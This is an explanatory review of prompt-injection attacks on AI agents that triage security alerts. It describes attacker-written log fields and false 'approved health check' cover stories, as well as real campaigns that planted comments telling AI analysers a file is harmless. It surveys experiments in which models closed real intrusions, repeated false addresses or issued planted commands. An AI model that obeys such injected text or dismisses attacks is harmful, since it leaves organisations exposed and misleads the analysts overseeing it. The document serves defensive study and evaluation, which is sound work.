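# Protecting security-response AI agents from prompt injection and checking their reasoning against their actions

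## Security-response agents and how attackers' text reaches them

A security-response agent uses a large language model to investigate security alerts and recommend or carry out a response. Such agents work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that monitor an organisation for attacks and respond to them. Much of the text they read comes from attackers, such as the web address an intruder requested, the username they tried, or the name they gave to a program. An attacker who expects a language model to read this text can word it so that the agent dismisses a real attack or acts against the wrong machine. Defenders have tried cleaning the text, limiting what the agent may do, and checking the agent's stated reasons against the evidence and the action.

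### One alert, from log to containment

In this invented case, a company runs a public web server. One night the server starts connecting every minute to an outside address it has never contacted before. An intruder has got in through a flaw in the website and started a program that reports back and waits for commands.

The server, the firewall and the company's other machines log which machine connected to which, when, and with what program. Software forwards these logs to a central store called a SIEM (security information and event management system), which makes them searchable and runs detection rules over them. The server's traffic matches a rule for regular outbound connections to unfamiliar addresses, so the SIEM raises an alert.

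The next step is triage, in which an analyst or a program closes the alert, sends it on for investigation or passes it to a person with more authority. An investigator then turns to the endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which run on each machine, record its processes and can cut it off from the network. The EDR record shows which process opened the connections and the command line that started it, which contains the program's name and any options and text that followed. Here the intruder typed words into the command line that falsely describe the process as an approved health check, a routine probe that administrators use to confirm that a server is up.

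If the investigator is not deceived, the next step is containment, which limits the attack by, for example, isolating the server, blocking the outside address or disabling an account. Many SOCs automate containment for common situations with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software. This software runs playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps such as "for this type of alert, look up the address, then block it". A playbook that never consults the command line does the same thing whatever the intruder typed there, which makes it rigid but also hard to manipulate.

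Addington's February 2026 workshop paper, *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, traces a rough progression from hand-written scripts in the 2000s to SOAR playbooks from about 2015 and agents from 2024. Playbooks fail when an attack departs from what their writers foresaw. An agent can query several tools, correlate logs, and form and test a hypothesis, all at machine speed, for analysts who face thousands of alerts a day. Agents now do reading that analysts used to do, so they are exposed, as analysts were, to whatever the intruder wrote.

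### Agents that summarise, recommend and act

The damage a fooled agent can do depends on what it may do without a person's approval. Some agents only summarise alerts for an analyst. Others recommend a verdict or a response, which a person accepts or rejects. Others have their own access to the firewall and the EDR tools and carry out containment themselves.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a March report from Google's incident-response arm, mostly describes the milder uses. SOC teams use a model to find patterns in a month or more of closed tickets, and analysts type a question in plain language and let the model write and run the EDR query. By September, the advice reported in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* was to match the model to the task, using small models to parse alerts and check indicators and keeping stronger ones for complex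 investigations. This saves money, but it also means that the weakest model is the first to process the attacker's text.

A model that only makes recommendations can still decide outcomes in practice. Suppose a model only labels alerts, and ordinary software closes every alert the model labels benign. No person ever sees those alerts, so in effect the model has closed them. Human review of every decision would prevent this, but as Addington points out, that much review removes the speed that was the reason for buying the agent, so there is steady pressure to review less.

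### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The problem arises when a developer combines their own instructions and someone else's text in one prompt, then treats the model's answer as though a firm boundary had separated the two. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no direct access to the system places text in material the model will read, in order to change what the model concludes or does. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that instruction.

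The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, a carelessly written site passes them on, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the alert and the log lines as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the log lines as data or train the model to give their instructions priority, but these methods only make the model less likely to follow commands in the logs and can't guarantee that it won't. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) gives the same root cause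 in its account of a survey by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories on its list of risks for agents.

Security logs are unusually easy for attackers to put text into. Attacking a document assistant requires getting a poisoned document in front of the right user, but any request to a public web server goes into the log that a security operations center (SOC) uses to detect attacks. A request that attempts a break-in can therefore also carry text meant for the model. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the places where an outsider can put this text: the browser identifier, the requested address, the body of the request, the domain names looked up, and the attempted username. These are attacker-written fields, meaning parts of a log or alert whose content an outsider can choose.

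The recruiter could strip invisible text from every CV and lose nothing of value, but a SOC that deletes the fields containing attackers' text also deletes evidence, so its agent has to read them. An attempted SQL injection appears in the requested address or the body of the request, and in the invented case the command line is among the first things a competent analyst would check.

Cleaning hostile text where it first appears is not enough either, as Mandiant found when testing a client's chatbot. Its red team (staff who attack a system with the owner's permission) entered hostile web code, which the chatbot neutralised in its ordinary replies. The raw text stayed in the application log. When the team asked the chatbot to summarise that log, it loaded the code into a browser running in the background, which gave the team access to other cloud resources. This was a web exploit that did not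 involve persuading a model, but attackers' text can reach an agent that reads logs by the same route.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Pandey and Bhujang assume a remote attacker with no credentials, no foothold in the network and no way to alter the logging system. The attacker knows that a language model eventually reads the logs but has never seen its prompt. Addington assumes a stronger attacker who is already inside the network, can create log entries by moving from machine to machine, and can give a hostile machine a reassuring name in the company's own style. In both papers, the attacker can influence the agent only by writing log content that it reads, and cannot alter the model, rewrite its prompt or operate the response tools.

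The invented case requires the attacker that Addington describes, because only someone who can already run programs on a server can write a process command line there. Which fields a defender has to distrust depends on the attacker's access. A stranger probing the website can write text into the fields of a web request, while an intruder can write it into process names, command lines, host names and whatever else the compromised machine reports about itself.

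With text alone, such an attacker can aim at two opposite results.

One is a dismissed attack, which Pandey and Bhujang divide into three forms: the model labels a malicious event benign, writes a summary that omits or downplays the attack, or recommends doing nothing. The agent needs no tools for any of these. In the invented case, the agent reads "approved health check" and closes the alert, and the intruder keeps the connection. If the agent has tools, the dismissal can also cover later attacks, as in Addington's example of an agent that obeys a line in a log and adds the attacker's address to the list of trusted addresses.

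The other is a containment action that hurts the defender. In a variant of the invented case, the intruder adds forged entries to the logs that the captured server sends to the SIEM. These entries name the company's network gateway, which joins the internal network to the internet, as the source of the suspicious traffic. An agent that acts may isolate the gateway, which takes the whole company offline, possibly including the SOC's own tools. Addington's test cases include some of this type, with spoofed logs that implicate internal machines. An agent can also do this kind of damage with no attacker misleading it. In one of Addington's examples, an agent wrongly decides that a Microsoft update server is malicious and blocks it, so no machine in the company receives patches.

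Guarding against one of these harms can make the other more likely. A SOC that fears dismissed attacks may tell its agent to distrust every innocent explanation and contain early, which makes it easier for an attacker to trick the agent into containing the gateway. To avoid outages, a SOC may instead require strong evidence before any containment, but then an intruder with a plausible command line is more likely to escape containment.

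### Attacks on deployed tools

Attackers already write text aimed at AI security tools. In the September edition of its AI risk report, Mandiant (2026) describes a series of incidents from March 2026 in which a group it tracks as UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, compromised software that other organisations install. The group used more than half a dozen methods against AI tools and open-source software, including prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and "LLM security scanners", presumably programs that ask a model whether code is safe. The word "manipulate" suggests that some of the injection worked, but Mandiant's description of the campaign does not name any scanner, explain the technique or give a success rate.

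Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) is more specific about the target, which was Cloudflare's own code screening. The company runs other people's code on its network and uses language models to check it for abuse. In March 2026, its analysts were investigating a surge of scripts for disguising internet traffic when they found one with thousands of lines of repetitive comments in several languages, all addressed to an AI auditor and vouching for the script. Cloudflare's published detection rates come from later experiments, in which staff inserted similar comments into known malicious or abusive scripts, so they do not show whether the original attempt worked. They do suggest that it was clumsy, because a few comments lowered detection in some models, while large numbers of them tended to raise suspicion. One of the cheaper models was the easiest to deceive,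 which is a concern for a SOC that uses its cheapest model to parse alerts.

The longest record comes from Cisco's threat-research group, Talos. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traces text aimed at AI analysis through 84 malware samples in four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a machine. It opens with a two-line comment that tells AI tools not to analyse the file and describes it as a harmless number generator. The comment has no effect when the program runs. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four actors. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so attackers may continue the practice even though the best techniques succeed in only about 35% of test runs.

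Some of this text is meant to stop the analysis rather than win a clean verdict. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* reports that SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, found Mac malware carrying 38 fake system messages about expired tokens, memory faults and repeated failures. The firm ties the malware to North Korea. The messages were meant to make an AI agent abandon or refuse the analysis. If nobody reviews abandoned analyses, the intruder gains as much from them as from a closed alert.

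All four accounts concern tools that read code and files. None describes an attack on an agent triaging live alerts from a SIEM, for which the evidence is still experimental. Perhaps few attackers have tried, since few SOCs have let agents close alerts unsupervised. But attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because a successful injection through a log leaves only one more closed alert among thousands, whereas malware samples end up in collections that researchers can search. Fetterman finds it somewhat reassuring that text written for a model has to be plain text and is therefore always detectable. This reasoning applies well to a comment addressed to AI tools but less well to a cover story, a false innocent explanation that gives no instruction, because an honest administrator might also write "approved health check".

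### The NCSC's position

David C says it is very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks rather than expect to eliminate them. He would put the main protections in ordinary program code that restricts what the system can do. He distrusts any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, as well as filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

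David C bases this argument on how models work and words it carefully. Better training could still make failures rare, but the argument rules out the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives. That matters because an attacker who can send requests all day does not need a high success rate.

One of the design rules he recommends, from an online exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, fits a SOC badly. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A security-response agent processes text from intruders, who should have no privileges, so on a strict reading it would not be allowed to do anything. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Help Net Security describes, is looser. It allows an agent any two of three properties without human approval: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the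 ability to communicate externally. A security-response agent has the first two as soon as it opens the logs, so it would need approval to communicate externally. The rule covers only part of the problem, because an agent that follows it could still wrongly close an intrusion alert as a health check, which requires no external communication.

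## Labelling, cleaning and constraining log text

A SOC cannot keep attackers' text out of its logs, but it can control how that text reaches the model and what form the model's answer takes. Labelling marks each field as untrusted data before the model reads it, filtering removes strings that look like instructions, and constrained output limits the answer to a short list of fixed options. A team can add all three safeguards without retraining the model or replacing the SIEM.

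### Labelling fields as untrusted

In the crudest design, a program joins the fields of a log entry into a single string and tells the model only that it is a security analyst. With labelling, the program wraps each field in tags that name it, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) states that anything between the tags is data and never an instruction. In the invented case, the words "approved health check" would be tagged as part of a command line, which gives the model some reason to discount them.

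But the tags are text too, so an attacker can write an imitation closing tag into a field to make whatever follows look as if it came from the developer. The usual remedy is escaping, in which the program replaces the characters that make up a tag with harmless codes before it builds the prompt. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a prototype that uses decoys to investigate cloud intrusions, proposes several changes, including escaping. The program would also cut fields supplied by outsiders to a fixed length and give the software that correlates events only a salted hash of each field, which is a scrambled code computed from the text and an added random value. Identical browser identifiers give the same code, so the software can still match them without processing the original text. The prototype does not include these changes yet, so their effect is unknown.

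The length limit is useful because documented limits can be wrong. Neaves (2025), in *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, showed that instructions in a browser identifier, a requested address or an attempted username could make a model report a false source address in its summary. In a 2026 follow-up published by his employer, the security company LevelBlue, he tried the same thing with failed Windows logins. The documentation he found limited usernames to 20 characters, but Windows recorded all 120 that he typed, and another 120 in the domain field. This was more than enough for instructions that made the model blame a payroll workstation. Microsoft decided that the issue did not need an immediate fix. Neaves shows that the attack can work, but he gives only one successful answer for each trick, from unnamed models with no safeguards in the prompt, so we can't tell how often it would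 succeed.

Escaping and length limits do not stop injected text that is short and contains no special characters, such as a claim that an administrator has approved the traffic. The effect of such a claim still depends on how much weight the model gives it.

### Filtering out instructions

A keyword filter searches each field for known patterns, such as commands to disregard the model's instructions, and replaces any match with a placeholder. It is fast enough to run on every log line and always gives the same output for the same input. However, as David C pointed out, an attacker can evade it by rephrasing.

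Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, planted 20 injections in synthetic alerts from the SIEM Wazuh. Their pattern filter stopped 3, while a language model, Google's Gemma 3, stopped 18 by checking each alert against a written list of attack types before the analysis began. With only 20 cases, the model's true rate could lie anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The test also suited this check, because the list named instruction overrides, changes of role, requests to reveal the prompt and forced actions, which are nearly the same categories as the injections in the test. A model that reads hostile text to judge it is also exposed to injection itself.

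Commercial filters did far worse on text that resembles ordinary operations. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid 32 commands in cloud logs, some of them worded as repair steps from a company's own incident manual. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one, Google's Model Armor none, and an open-source classifier one. Amazon's filter does not inspect the results of tool calls, which is how logs reach an agent. Shah reports that the filters caught the same commands once he removed the log formatting around them. He thinks that developers train such filters on bare injection phrases, and that timestamps, service names and error traces make a command look like legitimate content.

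An attacker can also split an instruction across several log entries. A filter that checks one entry at a time finds only harmless fragments, but the model combines them when it reads the batch. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, call this context stitching and report that it succeeded 76.4% of the time.

Removing only part of an injection can leave the harmful part in place. In one of Shah's tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the address the command would have sent data to. It then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a production system.

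Filtering can also delete evidence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* therefore proposes a test that would record separately whether the hostile string appears in the final report, whether the model acts on it, and whether an unintended tool call follows. The string should appear in the report, because the paper counts suppressed evidence as a separate failure. Gazani and colleagues sensibly have their system raise a high-severity alert with the sender's address when it blocks an injection, which gives an analyst a reason to investigate.

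Standard benchmarks tend to hide this drawback. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers and found that many defences score well by suppressing the outside material that an agent reads. This works on most benchmark tasks because the user's prompt spells out what to do, but triage depends on the outside material.

### Restricting the answer

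With constrained output, the software accepts only answers in a set form. This might be one of the labels benign, suspicious and malicious for triage, or one of three prewritten sentences for a response. An attacker's wording then cannot pass through the model to an analyst or another program. In LevelBlue's demonstrations, the summary repeated a false address. Constrained output would prevent this, provided that ordinary code copied the real address from the log.

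Limiting a model to a fixed list of actions does not ensure that it chooses the right one. The output check that Gazani and colleagues built allows four actions: blocking an address, deleting a file, stopping a process and doing nothing. If an intruder persuades the agent to do nothing, or the agent blocks the wrong address, its answer is still valid. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its tool, which has a model write small programs to extract data from logs. An injection could steer the model towards a program that passes every safety check but returns plausible, wrong results.

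### Four attacks against four defences

Pandey and Bhujang compared these safeguards in May 2026. For each condition, they generated 200 log entries from templates, using the field names and attack scenarios of two public research datasets. Of these, 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection, attempts to log in with stolen passwords, or data hidden in domain lookups. The other 80 were harmless. They added injected text to one attacker-written field in each malicious entry and left the harmless entries unchanged. They then asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify an entry, summarise it, or recommend a response.

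The researchers wrote four classes of injected text. A direct override is a command to ignore the model's instructions and call the entry benign. Forged authority, which they call persona hijack, is written as if it came from someone such as a SOC administrator who has already cleared the traffic. False structure, which they call context manipulation, imitates the end of the log data and adds a verdict, as if the analysis were over. Obfuscated text imitates encoded or machine-generated content.

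The experiment tested the model against each class of attack with no defence, with labelled fields, with labels plus a keyword filter, and with labels plus constrained output. Across the three tasks, this made 48 conditions. An attack succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign, advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. It also succeeded if the model's summary accepted the injected instruction, left out the attack, or ended with a benign conclusion that the log contradicted.

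Direct overrides had a 0% success rate on classification, even with no defence, and obfuscated text failed on every task. The table gives the success rates of the two attack classes that worked.

| Task | Attack | No defence | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification | False structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
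| Summary | Forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | False structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | False structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The main figures carry a margin of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Averaged over all four attack classes and all three tasks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with labels, 13.2% with the filter added to the labels, and 11.8% with fixed answers (constrained output) added instead. Pandey and Bhujang call constrained output their strongest defence based on this average, but it includes two attack classes that hardly ever worked. Over the six rows in the table, the two defences are about equal, cutting the rate from about 50% to 23% with the filter and 24% with fixed answers. An attacker can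 also choose which class to use. On classification, the best attack succeeds 22% of the time against the filter and 33% against fixed answers, so a SOC that mainly wants correct labels might prefer the filter despite its slightly worse average.

### When an added layer makes things worse

In the first row of the table, labels alone cut the success rate of forged authority on classification from 68% to 15%, but adding fixed answers to the labels raised it to 33%. This increase is the most surprising result, and it is too large for the margin of error to explain.

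Pandey and Bhujang point out that a restriction on the answer takes effect only after the model has read the forged claim. If the model then has very few answers to choose from, its deference to the supposed administrator leads it to judge more traffic benign. With more freedom, it might have mentioned the claim and still described the traffic as an attack. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The forged claim also reached the model intact when labels were the only defence, yet it succeeded much less often, so the cause must lie in how the restriction works. The paper is unclear about how it works, listing three permitted answers in one place and referring to a binary choice in another.

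The keyword filter may have backfired too. Direct overrides succeeded on 5% of summaries with labels alone and on 15% with labels and the filter. One possible reason is that the filter removed the stock phrase that the model had learned to treat as suspicious but left the rest of the request in place. A team has to test the combination of defences it will run, because it cannot predict how well they work together from how well each works alone.

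### How a summary fails without saying "benign"

False structure succeeded on 96% of undefended summaries, although Pandey and Bhujang found that none of those summaries carried an explicit benign label. Instead, the model left the attack out, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. A classification fails only when the model picks the wrong label, whereas planted text can influence any of the many small choices in a summary about what to mention and how firmly to put it. Fixed templates reduced the success rate to 38%, but the model could still pick a template that favoured a benign reading.

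This makes failed summaries hard to detect automatically. A monitor that looks for benign labels would pass nearly all of them, and an analyst who reads only the summary cannot see what is missing.

The paper's example of a successful attack seems inconsistent with its results. In the example, a summary describes a SQL injection attempt as routine traffic and says it "has been classified as benign", but the paper reports zero explicit benign labels for this attack under all four defences. The scoring may have looked for a separate verdict and ignored the word in running prose. If so, a simple word search would catch some of these failures after all.

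### How far the results carry

Gpt-4o-mini dates from 2024, and results like these go out of date quickly. For example, Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator of an analyst model using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would work 92% of the time on classification with no defences in place. The real figure was zero, probably because developers had trained their models against that well-known phrase. Forged authority may become less effective in the same way, but nothing in the study shows that it has.

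Differences between models are just as large. In April 2026, Shah gave eight models tools and permission to fix problems. The share of trials in which they issued the planted command word for word ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of its trials. A SOC therefore learns little about its own model from another model's rates.

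The zero for obfuscated text means even less, because the text was just ordinary, unencoded words behind a prefix that resembles an encoding marker. It is still unknown whether gpt-4o-mini would decode and follow an encoded instruction.

The model also had no tools, so it could only recommend actions. An agent with tools could check whether an administrator had approved the traffic, which might protect it, but it could also act on the false claim immediately. The study provides no evidence on which effect would be larger. It also does not report false-alarm rates for the 80 harmless entries, so a defence that made the model suspicious of everything would look just as good in the published results. The attackers had one attempt each and never revised their text after a failure.

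Karanjai and colleagues ran a larger study and found both stronger attacks and stronger defences. Their benchmark contains 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 carry injections meant to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average against three undefended production models. Combining input filtering, a more defensive system prompt and output validation reduced successful attacks by 90.4% and left a success rate of 8.4%.

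These figures are compatible with the smaller gains that Pandey and Bhujang found, because the attacks and models were different. They also never tested all three safeguards together, since their constrained mode left out the keyword filter. Even in the better result, about one attempt in twelve still got through, and Karanjai and colleagues conclude that people must keep overseeing security-critical decisions.

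### Which text reaches the model

Many tools search the logs for the excerpts most relevant to the analyst's question and put only those into the prompt, so an injection works only if the search selects it. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested such a tool with five small open models. The injection was placed in the browser identifier and was meant to make the summary name an attacker's email address as the contact for the incident. It succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%). The tool had no filter and its prompt contained no warning about untrusted data, so this rate applies to an undefended system.

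The overall figure combines nine very different settings. With 10 log entries, one of them poisoned, the attack succeeded 60.4% of the time. With 50 entries it never succeeded, even though the model received the poisoned entry in every run. In small batches, repeating the poisoned entry lowered the success rate to 13.6%, perhaps because the model treated the repeated text as noise. In two settings, the search never retrieved the poisoned entry, so their zero rates don't measure how the models respond to it. Excluding these two settings raises the overall rate to 20.7%.

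The low rates in large batches are weak reassurance for a SOC, because analysts investigating an incident narrow their search to a handful of suspicious events, and the attack did best under those conditions. The models also differed widely, with average attack success rates ranging from 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini. Emerging Evaluations Project warns that a model may resist an injection because it is worse at following instructions, including the analyst's.

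Attackers can also write text that the search is likely to find. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a user asked a group of cooperating agents to summarise emails on common topics. A single poisoned email made GPT-4o leak login keys more than 80% of the time, and the defences the researchers tried did not reliably keep such text out of the search results.

A SIEM may shorten, rewrite or drop fields as it stores them, before any search. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs that skip this stage, and they accept that it could help or hinder an attacker. Seymour, who works at Salesforce, catalogued the attacker-written fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM and tested whether text in each one reaches and steers the agents that read from the SIEM. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster from the 2026 security conference DEF CON 34, presents this work. A defender could use such a list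 to decide which fields to label, shorten or filter first. The conference's AI Village has published only an abstract, which contains no list of fields, no success rates and no indication of which defences worked.

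## False explanations in logs and limits on what a model may dismiss

Labels and filters target text that a model might mistake for an instruction or for part of the log's structure. A cover story is only a false explanation, so they don't target it.

### Why labelling does not stop a cover story

Even if labelling worked perfectly in the health-check case, a false statement in the command line could still mislead the model. The model would treat the text as data that an intruder may have typed, and would not obey it. But the text contains no instructions, and the model must still weigh it as evidence of whether the process is legitimate. Most command lines that mention a health check really do run one, so the model has some reason to accept the statement.

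Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *PIArena*, a platform for testing prompt injection. Most injections try to make a model do something its user did not ask for, such as adding a phishing link to a summary. If the attacker instead wants a false answer to the user's own question, the injection amounts to disinformation. The researchers report that many existing defences fail against such injections and think an effective one may be fundamentally hard to design.

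*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly concludes that separating instructions from data does not stop an agent from acting on false data, for example by passing it to a tool, even if the agent follows no outside instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, got past such defences by forging trusted details such as the author of a comment. An intruder can plant a cover story in a command line without forging such details, because the intruder really does write the command line.

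Labels still help, since they made forged authority much less effective in Pandey and Bhujang's classification test. A model can therefore discount a claim because of where it appears. But a model that discounted every innocent explanation would send nearly every false alarm to an analyst, and the SOC would gain little from it. To tell a real health check from a false one, the model needs information that the intruder did not write, such as the company's own schedule of checks. When the model lacks that information, the SOC can limit which alerts it may close.

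### A simulated company with known attacks

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a preprint dated 26 November, Canale (2026) tested both false explanations in logs and a limit on what a model may dismiss. He is the only author, and the architecture comes from his own design essay, but he reports many failures of that design and has published the code and result files.

The tests ran on a simulator modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. By default, the simulated company has 200 people, 343 managed devices and 166 machines running 23 services, and it produces about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources. The simulator plants 26 types of attack, such as a service that opens a command shell inside its container, or an engineer who uses emergency access when there is no emergency. It also adds legitimate activity that looks suspicious, including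 nightly backups and real emergencies. The simulator records which events belong to which attack, so Canale can check every decision against that record.

Detection rules and records of normal behaviour turn events into signals. A signal with score *s*, from a rule that fires *f* times a day, has the weight *w* = *s*/(1 + *f*/10), so a signal from a rule that fires ten times a day counts for half its score. A program keeps a risk score *r* for each person, device and service, and each new signal changes it to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). For example, two signals of weight 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. The risk halves every six hours. The program raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, if two different signals support it or one signal weighs at least 0.5.

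The triage model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as a person's role and usual working hours. Its prompt includes an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. It outputs a verdict of "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", a confidence from 0 to 1, and a list of the events it relied on. In the basic version, a "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert. Canale used two Google models for triage, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4.

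### Closed alerts and lost attacks

One intrusion can raise several alerts, so wrongly closing one does little harm if an analyst sees another. Canale therefore counts lost attacks, which are detected attacks that no analyst sees because the model closed every alert about them.

In a two-day run with 73 attacks, the detectors raised alerts about 39. With no model, analysts also received 32.7 false positives (alerts unrelated to any attack) a day. Flash-lite cut this to 2.7 and Gemini 4 to 3.3, a reduction of about 90%. But of the 59 alerts that showed the model part of an attack, flash-lite closed 31 and Gemini 4 closed 21. As a result, flash-lite lost 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%) and Gemini 4 lost 12 (31%).

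Hostile text explains little of this loss. Only a tenth of the attacker-written fields in that run contained it, all of it fixed instructions, which hardly worked when Canale tested them separately. The models mostly missed attacks because they misjudged logs that contained no hostile text. Every event they cited was in the alert, but when the alert concerned an attack, 56% of the events flash-lite cited and 68% of those Gemini 4 cited belonged to that attack. A SOC that only checked whether the cited events existed would have caught none of these mistakes.

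More information helped somewhat. Without the background on people and devices, flash-lite's pipeline brought 21% of all attacks to analysts instead of 30%. With tools to look up further events, the figure rose to 47%, but false positives rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. The tools raised Gemini 4's figure only from 37% to 41%.

### Fixed instructions and an attacker who retries

Canale tested fixed instructions, including imitation tool calls and commands to classify the activity as benign, by running the same simulated period with and without them. Even when every attacker-written field in an attack's own events carried such text, flash-lite closed only one case because of it, and it kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of the text and became more likely to call the cases malicious. This agrees with Pandey and Bhujang's finding that direct overrides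 never worked on classification.

The next attacker was adaptive, meaning that it used some result of each attempt to revise the next one. Flash-lite, in this role, wrote a string for fields the intruder controls, such as a program's path, its command line, or the justification for emergency access, then received the triage model's verdict and tried again. In three simulated worlds, 46 attack cases had such fields.

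When flash-lite was the target, it closed 19 of the 46 cases before the attacker wrote anything. It closed 22% of the other 27 at the attacker's first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Including the cases it closed unprompted, the intruder escaped in 34 of 46. Canale tested Gemini 4 on 28 cases before reaching his budget cap. It closed four unprompted and 17% of the other 24 at the first attempt, but no more in the next three attempts.

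The strings that worked gave false, harmless-sounding explanations. One was the path of a debugging program, renamed to suggest that the operations team had authorised it for an urgent repair. Others included a ticket number or described a command shell as a health check, much as the intruder did in the invented case.

Some of these successes may be luck. In the test of fixed instructions, about 10% of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the injected text, and eight attempts give the attacker eight chances at such a change. Canale reports no comparison with eight rounds of meaningless text, which would show how much the stories contributed. Luck doesn't seem to explain Gemini 4's results, though, because random changes would probably have produced a few more closures in the later rounds.

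The experiment also makes retrying easier than it would be in practice. A real intruder would have to infer the verdict, perhaps from whether the connection survives. In the experiment, 85% of attempts against flash-lite and 81% of those against Gemini 4 ended in a "malicious" verdict, and a real intruder could lose access to the machine after just one.

But an intruder could test strings on a commercial model before attacking. Canale has some evidence that this would work even if the SOC used another model. He tried the strings written against the two Gemini models on a small model he had trained for triage. The share of prompts on which it closed the case rose from 28% to between 36% and 40%. For a version with further training, the share changed less, from 15% to between 13% and 21%.

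### Deciding what the model may close

Canale responds by putting a policy layer, which is ordinary program code, around the model. In his complete pipeline, it works as follows:

1. If a signal scores at least 0.9 and comes from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day, the program sends it straight to an analyst.
2. If an alert has a risk of 0.9 or more, the program sends it to an analyst without calling the model.
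3. The model reads the remaining alerts. The program closes an alert only if the model answers "benign" with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, and otherwise passes it to an analyst.

In the health-check case, suppose that the regular connections and the unfamiliar address each produce a signal of weight 0.5. The risk is 0.75, so the model reads the alert, and the intruder's story may persuade it. If the unfamiliar program adds a signal of weight 0.6, the risk reaches 0.9 and an analyst sees the alert regardless of what is in the command line. The intruder's explanation cannot lower the risk, because the program that calculates it does not interpret the explanation. The intruder can still keep the risk low by setting off fewer signals.

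Adding the risk and confidence limits to Canale's basic triage system only partly solved the problem. The limits recovered six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had missed, but added 4.6 false positives a day. Against the adaptive attacker, they cut flash-lite's closure rate within eight attempts from 56% to 30%, and Gemini 4's within four attempts from 17% to 8%. The health-check story was one of those that still got past flash-lite.

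### Results for the complete pipeline

The complete pipeline also detects attacks better. Its rules include exceptions for each company's normal activity, and it spreads risk across a graph that links people, devices and services that appear together in events. Canale ran the pipeline on three two-day worlds, and it detected 127 of the 209 attacks in them. The first two steps of the policy ensure that analysts would see 102 of the detected attacks whatever the model answers. The other 25 were exposed, meaning that the model's verdicts could keep analysts from seeing them.

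Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Without the risk and confidence limits, it would have lost four attacks and left 2.5 fewer false positives a day. Losing none of 25 is still compatible with a true loss rate as high as about one in nine.

After fixing the configuration, Canale generated three new worlds. In these, Gemini 4 lost four detected attacks, again with 5.8 false positives a day. Canale does not say how many attacks were exposed in the new worlds, so there is no loss rate to compare with the earlier zero. He concludes that the zero was specific to the first three worlds and that the pipeline cannot guarantee it.

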